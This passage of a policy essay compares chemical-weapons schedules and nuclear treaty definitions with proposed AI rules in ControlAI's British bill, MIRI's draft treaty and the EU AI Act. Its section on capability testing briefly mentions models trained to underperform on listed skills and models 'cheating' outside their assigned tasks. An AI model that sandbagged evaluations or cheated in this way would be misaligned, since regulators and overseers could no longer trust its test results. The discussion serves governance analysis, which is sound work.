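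The amendment mainly affected lawful work. Before June 2020, a defence laboratory could make a small amount of a Novichok to test an antidote without reporting it under the Schedule 1 rules. After that, its government had to describe the facility, declare past and planned production every year, and admit inspectors. The new entries were also subject to the one-tonne ceiling.

These duties did not apply to facilities that had already closed. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say they developed the agents. Costanzi and Koblentz observe that if the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new Schedule 1 entries. If Russia had developed weapons there, it would still have had to declare the site under Article III, but that duty depends on the state admitting what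 it did.

Listing also helped inspectors recognise the agents. In 2021 and 2022 the Executive Council approved adding data on newly scheduled chemicals to the OPCW's analytical database, a reference collection for identifying samples.

### The gap between what is banned and what is inspected

The drawback of using separate definitions for prohibition and inspection is that chemicals can be banned without anyone routinely checking for them. A factory that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare under the schedules, and the category for organic chemicals does not cover chlorine because it contains no carbon.

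That category narrows the gap by bringing inspectors into versatile plants regardless of what they make. But inspections there aim particularly to verify the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors may take samples to look for "undeclared scheduled chemicals". A plant making a new, unlisted nerve agent could pass these checks, though its equipment or safety precautions might still arouse suspicion, especially if excessive for the declared product.

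Kelle thinks this limitation is inherent in using lists to carry out a general prohibition. He recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document. A reaffirmation would mainly have helped officials who think the ban covers only the scheduled chemicals, and it would not have led to inspections at any additional sites.

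Members could also add more chemicals to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz recommend adding more carbamates and two families of Novichoks. Schedule 1 now lists only a single molecule from one of those families. Close relatives of that molecule are banned as weapons but do not have to be declared, and the agent used against Navalny appears to have been one of them. This gap is a good argument for broader entries, especially since the known Novichoks have no reported peaceful use and listing them would burden few companies. Members had not adopted the recommendation by September 2025, when Schedule 1 in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* still ended with the carbamates added in 2020.

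Adding more chemicals to the schedules would do little to prevent assassinations, because a poisoner needs only a tiny amount and routine inspections are designed to detect production on a larger scale. Even a complete list would not lead inspectors to an undeclared room where someone was making a few grams.

Under the treaty, a member can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any location in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. These inspections do not depend on the schedules, so they could in principle close much of the gap the schedules leave. No state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain neither requested one nor invoked the treaty's formal clarification procedure, although Russia suggested a bilateral version of that procedure. A government that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if the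 inspectors find nothing, especially when the evidence is small enough to move before they arrive.

### New chemicals and artificial intelligence

AI could widen the gap by making unlisted poisons easier to find. In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate new chemicals of concern, including some that the existing schedules may not explicitly cover. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical.

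If a newly designed agent belonged to a listed family, both the ban and the declaration rules would cover it. The declaration rules would not cover an agent with a new core structure until members amended the schedule, which takes about a year if everyone agrees. Members would also have to know that the agent existed, and its inventor would have good reason to keep it secret.

AI could weaken the schedules by finding new ways to make known chemical weapons. *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025) reports the board's earlier warning that people could misuse AI in this way. The precursors on Schedules 2 and 3 reflect the production routes the negotiators knew about. If a program found a practical route to sarin from unlisted ingredients, sarin would still be on Schedule 1, but declarations of precursors would give no early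 warning of production by that route.

The working group was also concerned about laboratories where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out, sometimes for customers elsewhere. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading. They reduce the need for practical skill, which the group warned could change the traditional signs of weapons work. For example, if one person can order the work remotely, investigators may have less chance of noticing a suspicious team of chemists.

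The group recommended that the OPCW formally monitor these laboratories, work with their developers, run exercises based on realistic cases, and develop indicators of AI misuse to share with members. These measures could help governments notice an unlisted danger sooner, but they would not by themselves oblige a laboratory to declare its work.

AI may also help with existing inspections. The group proposed using it to digitise old and new declarations, extract their data and flag inconsistencies, with people making the final judgement. Such a system could detect a mismatch between a company's reported purchases and its output, but it would have no such records for a plant that fell below every threshold or made only chemicals outside the declaration rules.

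## Whether AI capabilities and resources can be put on a schedule

Members of the chemical treaty can update its schedules without renegotiating the ban, and several AI rules, proposed or in force, have similar provisions. ControlAI's British bill lists "precursors" to superintelligence, and ministers could extend the list by regulation. MIRI's draft treaty sorts AI research into categories that its agency could revise, and the European Union's AI Act already contains criteria that officials can amend. These lists will work only if regulators can recognise the items on them.

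### What makes a chemical suitable for a schedule

Laboratories can identify a scheduled chemical with a test that others can repeat. Two laboratories that receive parts of the same sample should agree on whether it contains sarin, regardless of who made it or why. Sarin also has the same structure it had when negotiators listed it, so its entry doesn't go out of date. Governments can weigh a chemical's danger against its peaceful uses, which is why sarin is on Schedule 1 and phosgene, which civilian industry uses on a large scale, is on Schedule 3.

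In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that AI changes the inspector's question from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous. They attribute this to dual use, contrasting sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is a little unfair, because phosgene also has civilian uses and inspectors still manage to monitor it. They can identify and weigh phosgene before anyone argues about its purpose. With an AI model, inspectors have to judge whether an ability is dangerous before they can establish that there is something to inspect.

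### The precursors in the British bill

ControlAI's bill divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. Under clause 4, a resource must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput and be an essential input to a process that materially contributes to developing ASI. Ministers would have to list compute, which the bill defines as the capacity of chips and systems designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work. They could add other resources, perhaps training data.

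A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to ASI. Clause 5 requires ministers to list four:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems;
- manipulating people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm;
- obtaining money or credit sufficient to acquire staff, services or other resources;
- designing, making or procuring high-risk technology, including weapons of mass destruction and vehicles or robots that can injure people.

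The system must be able to do these things "independently". A person may provide access or carry out the system's instructions, but the skill is not independent if a person meaningfully directs the important steps.

An accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. Clause 6 requires ministers to list automated AI research, the objective of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy".

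The word "precursor" fits compute better than it fits skills. In chemistry a precursor is an ingredient, and a factory that can't obtain thiodiglycol can't make mustard gas by that route. Compute is also an ingredient, but a precursor skill is closer to a sign of general ability. Preventing a model from learning to break into computers would remove one danger, but it would not necessarily keep the model from becoming superintelligent in other ways. It could also hide a warning sign if developers trained the model to do badly at the listed skills while its general ability kept growing.

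The skills also differ from chemical entries in how they are described. The entry for sarin and its relatives describes a structure, which a chemist can check, while the entry for cyber attack describes an effect, an intrusion into someone's computer. The Chemical Weapons Convention does define toxic chemicals by their effects in Article II, where the general ban needs broad wording, but its schedules use structures and names.

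Read literally, some entries cover ordinary work. A bank's share-trading program may adapt to the market and earn money without anyone directing each trade, and the bill sets no minimum sum. Work designed to materially improve that skill would count as facilitating ASI under clause 7. The bank could reply that clause 5 requires a precursor skill to suggest that superintelligence is near, and that trading profits do not. The bank would probably win, but it should not have to make that argument to avoid a charge that carries life imprisonment.

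The definition of automated AI research has the opposite fault. A system has material autonomy only if no person has specified or approved its objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. A company could therefore escape the definition by having an employee approve every stage without reading the plans. Clause 5 closes this loophole for skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". ControlAI could use the same words in clause 6.

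### Testing for a capability

A model's test score depends partly on how the test is set up, and especially on the harness, the software around the model that presents the task, manages the information the model can draw on, and passes on its actions. The same model might score 60 per cent with a simple harness and 95 per cent with one that manages the information better.

A law that applied to every model scoring above 80 per cent would cover this one with the second harness but not with the first. The law could specify the harness, which would at least make it fair to compare models. But a criminal would use whichever harness worked best, so a regulator worried about danger would want to know the highest score anyone could obtain. That score can rise months after the test because someone has written better software, even if the model has not changed. A capability test can therefore show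 that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one.

Scores can also be too high because a model can cheat on a test, a problem chemists don't face when they test a sample. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by Britain's AI Security Institute on what the institute calls "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its assigned task or forbidden by the rules. The research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable.

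Some of the listed skills are hard to test. For example, researchers could not ethically let a system try to persuade people to injure themselves. They can use actors, simulated people or harmless requests instead, but then someone has to judge whether success in the substitute test implies success at the real task.

The British bill leaves much of this to experts. Under clause 13, an improvement in a skill is "material" if someone with relevant expertise, considering the available evidence, would call it a meaningful increase. Ministers may prescribe tests and thresholds, but a court would not treat the results as conclusive evidence. That is sensible given how much scores vary, but it means that a trial could depend on two experts who had tested the same model with different harnesses and reached opposite conclusions.

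Clause 25 would let government inspectors operate a company's system, forbid the company to watch, and keep the details of the test secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to pass, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test. Chemical analysis is convincing because others can repeat it. A court would be reluctant to convict on a result that the defence could not examine. Secret tests are therefore better suited to deciding where inspectors should look next than to proving an offence.

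The agency maintaining such a list would need staff who can run and interpret these tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical treaty, also limits its inspectors to seven years of service and loses expertise as a result. An AI agency with the same limit would lose people who are much harder to replace.

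### Weighing danger against peaceful use

The table matches each of the bill's precursors with the chemical schedule it most resembles. The matches are rough, and reasonable people could place some precursors one schedule higher or lower.

| Precursor in the bill | Peaceful work that needs it | Closest chemical schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Defence against those weapons | 1 |
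| Breaking into computer systems | Authorised security testing | 2 |
| Automated AI research | Developing medical and scientific models | 2 |
| Manipulating people into serious harm | None, but ordinary persuasion uses much the same skill | 1 for the harm, 3 for the skill |
| Obtaining money | Trading, sales and fundraising | 3 |
| Designing vehicles and robots | Engineering | 3 |
| Compute | Almost any large AI service | 3 |

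Weapon design is the only entry that clearly belongs with sarin, but a regulator could not apply Schedule 1 controls to it in the same way. The chemical treaty can limit a state to one tonne of nerve agents and confine most production to one small facility without restricting its pesticide industry. A model that can design a nerve agent relies on chemistry that it also needs to design pesticides and medicines, so the regulator cannot isolate that one ability. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which clause 13 would require, may keep a model from learning specific recipes, but it will do less to limit the model's general understanding of chemistry.

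Programming is not on the bill's list, and no minister would want to add it, because writing software is one of the main reasons people buy AI models. But programming skill also helps attackers, who look for the same errors that programmers correct. Listing it would mean regulating much of the AI industry, while leaving it out would let developers improve a listed skill by improving an unlisted one. The bill addresses this in clause 13 with a duty to manage harmless abilities that could improve dangerous ones. That duty is reasonable for a safety team, but it removes one of the main advantages of a schedule, which is that a company can read the list and know whether it applies.

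Compute is easier to measure than capabilities, but it has so many peaceful uses that the amount someone has is a poor indicator of danger. The same is true of Schedule 3 chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only declarations and light inspections for them, and only for large quantities.

### MIRI's categories of research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty applies a similar idea to research. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, restricted research includes improvements to the methods used to create leading models, methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware, work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips or better ways to make them. A research division of the treaty's agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled research and let the agency review it. They would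 have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

The two categories resemble a pair of schedules, one for monitoring and one for prohibition, but their entries are ideas. An inspector who reads a proposal for a new training method may not be able to tell how much it will improve a model, because researchers often find that out only by trying it on a large scale. Separating peaceful uses from prohibited ones is no easier, because a method that halves the cost of training saves money for both a hospital and a secret ASI project.

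The original wording restricts any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would include making an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The narrower November 2025 revision by Scher and colleagues restricts improvements to general-purpose training that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. It also no longer automatically restricts every alternative to machine learning. The revision is easier to justify because it would leave many more researchers unrestricted, but it is harder to apply because the agency must predict which improvements will be significant.

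Listing a research method has another drawback, which the Novichok agents also illustrated. The agency has to describe the method to warn researchers that it is forbidden, and an unscrupulous laboratory may learn from the description what to try. Scher and colleagues point to an American precedent that partly avoids this problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made broad categories of nuclear information secret by default and left officials to release what was harmless. No court has settled whether the rule is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. The government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the question was resolved.

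Article IV of the revised draft lists approved techniques that inspectors would check for in any training run above 10²² operations. This list meets the conditions for a schedule better than the research categories in Article VIII do, because inspectors can examine the code and an established technique does not change from year to year. The agency also does not have to foresee every dangerous invention, because anything new is forbidden until someone approves it. Scher and colleagues add that an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of restricted research.

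The approved list would delay harmless improvements until they were permitted, and under the revised draft either the United States or China could refuse permission. Developers might also present a new technique as a small variation on an old one, and inspectors would then have to make much the same kind of judgement that makes research hard to classify. But judging a particular piece of code is easier than judging where a line of research might lead.

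### The European Union's adjustable criteria

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already places general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, but the developer may present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risks.

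The European Commission may also place a model in this class by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and the number of registered users. The Act presumes high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered businesses.

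Annex XIII resembles the guidelines for the chemical schedules in that officials weigh several factors, none of which is essential. But the chemical guidelines help members decide what to put on a list, which companies can then simply check, whereas the Commission applies its criteria to one model at a time. Judging individual models avoids some of the difficulty of identification, because a model is a file that anyone with a copy can recognise exactly. However, retraining the model even slightly produces a different file. The chemical schedules cover altered molecules by listing whole families, but nobody has found a structural feature shared by all the dangerous modified versions of a model.

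The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keeps the definition current without amendment. This comparison would be a poor basis for a prohibition, because the most advanced models might all be fairly safe in one year and all dangerous in another, and the definition would apply equally in both.

The Commission can also change the thresholds, add benchmarks and revise the annex through delegated acts, rules it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a way to revise limits quickly without full parliamentary approval. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can still block a change, normally within three months.

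The Act can tolerate such loose criteria because models in the stricter class may still be sold. Their developers must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If the Commission wrongly puts a model in this class, the developer does some unnecessary work.

### Keeping the list current

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical treaty's 1997 inspection rules have needed little change. An unopposed change to the chemical schedules takes about a year, and the first Novichok proposal took 19 months to come into force. If an AI treaty used the same procedure, an entry based on the best models at the time could be out of date before it took effect.

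Once the leading models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more capable, so a list that relied on it would need new tasks as well as new limits.

Entries for inputs last longer, but a sudden invention can make them outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. That was about two years of ordinary progress at once, and an annual review would have come too late.

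Capability tests can help set a limit on computation even when they are too imprecise for a legal definition. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. They would instead use a broad set of tests to adjust the limit on computation. If a new model matched the previous best with less computation, the limit would come down, with a large safety margin to allow for errors. Similarly, under Article XIII of MIRI's draft, the agency tests declared models and uses the results to decide whether to revise its limits. A misleading score would then make the limit somewhat too high or too low, and officials could correct it at the next review.

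The British bill allows fairly quick changes, but it depends on ministers to make them. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve adding a new skill, whereas a new resource would take effect unless one of them objected. Ministers would also have to review the reasoning behind their safety rules at least every six months. A government that disliked the law could still list only the precursors it was obliged to list. This is a realistic concern, since the present government has declined to support the bill even though more than 70 MPs and peers have asked it to (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

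MIRI's draft has the fastest procedure. Under Article III, if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the agency's staff, may immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs supervision, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council has 15 members. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, they decide by a simple majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep the change in force. In the revised version, either the United States or China could veto the change.

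This gives one official, the Director-General, a great deal of power. A laboratory could start a project legally and learn the next day that it had become banned research. The draft allows force against forbidden ASI work as a last resort, so a change in the research rules could also affect what counts as a target. No provision prevents the Director-General from reissuing the same change when the 30 days end.

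Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency. The comparison is a good argument for some agreement if one shares their expectations about superintelligence, but a much weaker argument for letting one person ban research overnight. The Director-General could have an emergency power to suspend large training runs and demand reports, while the council kept the power to ban new kinds of research.

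The British bill's emergency power is narrower because it applies to particular companies. Clause 29 would let a minister order a developer to stop or change an activity, even if the developer had broken no law, when a precursor skill in one of its systems posed a material risk to national security or was approaching that level. Each order could last up to six months, and the minister would have to state the grounds for it, consider less restrictive measures, and explain any renewal to Parliament. Such a power lets a government respond to an unexpected danger without first rewriting the list for everyone.

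### Listing for monitoring and listing for a ban

Compute and AI chips are the most suitable entries for a schedule, because inspectors can count them and their definitions last for years. Approved training techniques come next, at least where inspectors can read the code. Results on specified tests can trigger closer attention if the law names the test harness and officials replace the tests regularly. Skills defined by their effects, such as manipulation, are much less suitable. Research objectives are the least suitable, because inspectors have to infer them from what people write and do.

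How precise an entry must be depends on the consequences for the people it covers. If a list only requires developers to report, a vague entry causes some needless paperwork, which a regulator can reduce by answering questions in advance. Omissions are also less serious, provided that a general ban still covers whatever was left out, as the chemical ban covered Novichoks before they were on any schedule. A criminal offence needs a more precise definition, because people must be able to tell beforehand what is criminal and a court must be sure that the accused did it. If a model's high score depends on the choice of harness, that score is still a good reason to inspect the developer, but it is very poor grounds for a conviction.

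The British bill uses its lists both to regulate and to criminalise. A new precursor skill would come under the safety rules and the emergency power, and work designed to improve it would become an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment. Automated AI research, or any accelerant that ministers added, would be a crime as soon as it was listed. Compute is the easiest precursor to measure, but the bill mainly requires it to be registered and reported, so the heaviest penalties depend on the entries that are hardest to identify.

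ControlAI could defend its broad wording by pointing out that the measurable things are not the dangerous ones, and that criminal law often uses broad standards. Dangerous driving is an offence in Britain, although no statute lists every way to drive dangerously. But jurors know what competent driving looks like, and courts have decided thousands of dangerous driving cases. They have no such knowledge or precedents for judging a "material improvement" in an AI system's ability to manipulate people.

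The bill would be stronger with separate monitoring and criminal lists. Ministers could add skills to the monitoring list quickly and on incomplete evidence, and developers would then have to test for those skills, report the results and admit inspectors. Moving a skill to the criminal list would require an agreed test, a stated threshold and a new vote in Parliament. Few skills would qualify now. Weapon design is the most likely candidate because it has the fewest peaceful uses, but the offence would still have to specify what a model must be able to do and under what conditions.

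## How nuclear agreements define explosive devices and weapons-usable material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains the best-known object ban, which prohibits a thing because of what it is or can do, whatever its owner intends. Most states may not have a nuclear explosive device for any purpose, whereas a waterworks can justify having chlorine by its purpose. The uranium and plutonium that could be used to make such a device have many lawful uses, so governments control them with quantities and lists instead of a similar ban.

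### The undefined device

Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by UNODA, obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It also forbids these states to receive such devices from anyone or accept help in making them. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer devices or help others build them.

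The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon" or "other nuclear explosive device". It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded either before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no country can qualify later by building a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and had to give them up before it joined the treaty in 1991.

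The negotiators considered defining nuclear weapons. Shaker (2016), whose history of the negotiations first appeared in 1980, records that an American text of March 1966 left a blank for a definition after the words "nuclear weapons". The American delegates thought a definition was necessary but that technical experts could write it later, and nobody ever did. Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the American arms control agency, suggested a political reason, which was that a definition excluding aircraft and missiles might have drawn attention to a Soviet concession over the nuclear arrangements between the United States and its NATO allies.

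The missing definition caused little trouble because the main negotiators understood the term the same way. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the vehicles that deliver them. Soviet diplomats had seen this interpretation in advance and did not object. The ban also covers defensive devices, such as nuclear demolition charges and warheads for shooting down missiles. Leaving the term undefined was fairly safe in 1968 because nuclear weapons had existed for 23 years and both superpowers had thousands of them.

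### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" refers to devices for civil engineering. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, build dams and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 tests for these purposes, and the Soviet Union more than 100. So a state that said it wanted nuclear explosives for peaceful uses could have been sincere.

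American delegates argued in August 1966 that a state's sincere peaceful intent was not enough, because no state could learn to detonate a device for peaceful purposes without also learning to detonate a weapon. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union put the broader phrase "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" into their identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Shaker, the negotiators all agreed that nobody could distinguish peaceful devices from weapons, and most states concluded that an exception for peaceful devices would be a loophole.

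An owner can turn lawful chlorine into a weapon as quickly as he can a peaceful nuclear device, yet the chemical treaty allows him to keep it. The treaties differ because a single nuclear device can destroy a city, while few countries needed one for peaceful projects such as digging canals. Negotiators could ban peaceful nuclear devices without shutting down an industry, which they could not have done with chlorine.

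In return, under Article V, non-nuclear states were to receive the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs. The nuclear-weapon states would supply the devices and keep control of them. No country ever received this service, since interest in such projects faded as their costs and radioactive fallout became clearer.

Brazil was not satisfied with this offer and proposed amendments in October 1967 and February 1968 that would have let every party develop its own explosives for civil uses, but neither succeeded. Another government accepted the ban on the understanding that it would lapse if scientists found a way to tell a peaceful device from a weapon. The treaty contains no such condition, so peaceful devices would stay banned after such a discovery unless the treaty were amended.

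### The Latin American definition

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states signed in February 1967, defines a nuclear weapon in Article 5 (*Treaty of Tlatelolco*, 2002 edition by OPANAL, the agency that administers it). The device must be "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner", which distinguishes a bomb from a reactor, and must have "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". A missile or aircraft that carries the device is not part of the weapon if the two are separable.

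The second condition concerns the device's characteristics rather than its owner's aim. Shaker contrasts it with the United States Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon, or weapon development or testing. A device built to dig a canal might not be a weapon under the American definition, but it is one under the Latin American definition if an army could use it.

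Article 18 complicates this by allowing explosions for peaceful purposes, even with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", if they comply with the rest of the treaty, especially Article 5. Brazil and Argentina read this as a right to build peaceful devices immediately. The United States and others replied that every existing device was suitable for war, so Article 5 would prohibit it and Article 18 would have no effect until someone invented a device that was not.

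The American reading fits the proviso better, although it leaves the words about similar devices with almost no effect. Argentina and Brazil settled the dispute in practice in 1991, when they agreed to prohibit all nuclear explosive devices as long as nobody could tell peaceful devices from weapons.

A state that wanted to use Article 18 would have had to announce the nature and origin of the device and the place, purpose and expected force of the explosion. It would also have had to let observers watch the preparations. The observers could have checked whether the explosion matched its description, but the state would still have learned how to make a bomb. The NPT leaves less room for this dispute because it bans peaceful nuclear explosives as well as weapons, so its drafters never had to say which characteristics make a device suitable for war.

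### India's test

India refused to sign the NPT and tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), India had made the plutonium in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor peacefully. Abraham and Ramana quote the Canadian agreement, under which the reactor and its products were for "peaceful purposes only".

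India did not consider a peaceful explosion a breach of that promise. The National Security Archive notes that India had insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. On the day of the test, India's foreign secretary told Schneider, the deputy head of the American embassy, by telephone that India was absolutely opposed to military uses and saw large possibilities for using explosions in mining. He said India had stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons.

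The United States had rejected this interpretation in advance. In a cable to its embassy in New Delhi, the State Department (1970) called the technology of peaceful explosives "indistinguishable" from that of weapons and their development "tantamount" to developing weapons. On 16 November 1970, American officials gave India's atomic energy commission in Bombay a formal note warning that using plutonium from CIRUS in an explosive would not count as peaceful use. The State Department (1972) later attached the note to a policy paper, and Schneider recalled the warning in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, after the test.

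India and the United States interpreted the same words differently, and neither reading was absurd. The projects that the superpowers were running at the time gave India's reading some support. But the United States was more realistic about what India would learn from the test. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, admitted in 1997 that the device was a bomb, and India tested more weapons in 1998.

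Article II of the NPT would have left no room for interpretation, because any nuclear explosive device would have violated it. India's case is therefore good evidence that banning an object can settle an argument that a promise of peaceful use leaves open. It also shows the limits of such a ban, since India had not joined the treaty and was not bound by it.

### When manufacture begins

The NPT does not specify when work on a device becomes "manufacture". A finished bomb is plainly illegal, but a state can spend years producing uranium, studying explosives and running calculations before it assembles one. If only assembly were illegal, other governments would learn of the breach too late.

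In July 1968, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate how he interpreted Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said a state would violate it by building a prototype nuclear explosive or by producing parts that had no other use. Enriching uranium or storing it for a peaceful programme would not violate it, provided international inspectors could monitor the work. For cases in between, he thought evidence of an activity's purpose would tend to show whether a state was complying.

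Foster's answer was sensible, but it makes purpose legally relevant again for each step toward a device that also has a peaceful use. Once a device exists, its purpose is irrelevant. Foster was also speaking for only one government, and other parties could draw the line at a later step.

The treaty bans explosive devices, which also leaves a gap for non-explosive military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 1966 that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a nuclear weapon. A state without nuclear weapons may therefore fuel submarines with highly enriched uranium, and the standard inspection agreement lets it remove that fuel from ordinary monitoring while it is in use. The fuel could be suitable for a bomb, though no state has been caught making one this way.

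### Source material and special fissionable material

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by its composition. The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, published in 2022, quotes the two definitions in the agency's founding Statute:

- **Source material** is natural uranium, uranium depleted in the isotope 235, and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate.
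- **Special fissionable material** is plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, together with any material that contains them.

Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain one by itself. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. Inspectors also care about thorium and uranium-238 because a reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233 and uranium-238 into plutonium-239.

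The legal category of special fissionable material includes both power-station fuel, enriched to about 4 per cent uranium-235, and bomb material enriched to 90 per cent. The IAEA therefore divides enriched uranium at 20 per cent. Uranium at or above that level is highly enriched, and the agency treats it as "direct use" material, which a state could put in a bomb without enriching it further. Uranium below 20 per cent is low enriched and "indirect use". Plutonium is also direct-use material unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off enough heat to power spacecraft.

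The Statute allows the IAEA's Board of Governors to add other materials, but under the standard inspection agreement an addition binds a state only if that state accepts it. Revising the chemical schedules is easier because a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. Neptunium and some forms of americium could also fuel a nuclear explosive, but the Statute's definitions do not include them. The IAEA monitors them through a separate scheme with the states concerned, which gives inspectors some information without changing the materials' legal category.

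The agency also considers uranium's enrichment when it decides how closely to supervise a site. It multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment to get "effective kilograms". For example, 625 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent and 25 kilograms at 20 per cent each count as one effective kilogram. A site that normally uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility", for which the state must supply detailed design information.

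### Significant quantities

The IAEA bases the size of the loss that inspectors must be able to detect on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
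|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Same as plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

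The figures for enriched uranium give the mass of uranium-235 only. A significant quantity is therefore 1,875 kilograms of uranium for reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, but about 28 kilograms for uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

The conversion times assume that a state has already built all the factories, tested its methods with substitute materials, and assembled the other parts of the bomb. A state that hadn't done this would need longer. The assumption is cautious because inspectors who visit every month can't be sure of noticing missing material in time if it takes only a week to convert.

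Inspectors use the significant quantity as a detection goal. They try to confirm that a state has not removed that much material from a site, either all at once or in small amounts over the accounting period. To do this, they compare the operator's records with their own measurements and check whether any difference is larger than measurement error could explain. A state may lawfully hold more than a significant quantity under inspection, as Japan does with its tonnes of plutonium, but diverting even 1 kilogram to a bomb project would break the rules.

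### Whether the quantities are too high

A state could build a nuclear bomb with less material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often describe the figure as the minimum needed. For plutonium, the IAEA's figure is 8 kilograms, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. Moore notes that the United States Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

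*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier report in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, called the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and proposed cutting them to about an eighth. The significant quantity would then be 1 kilogram for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing roughly 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

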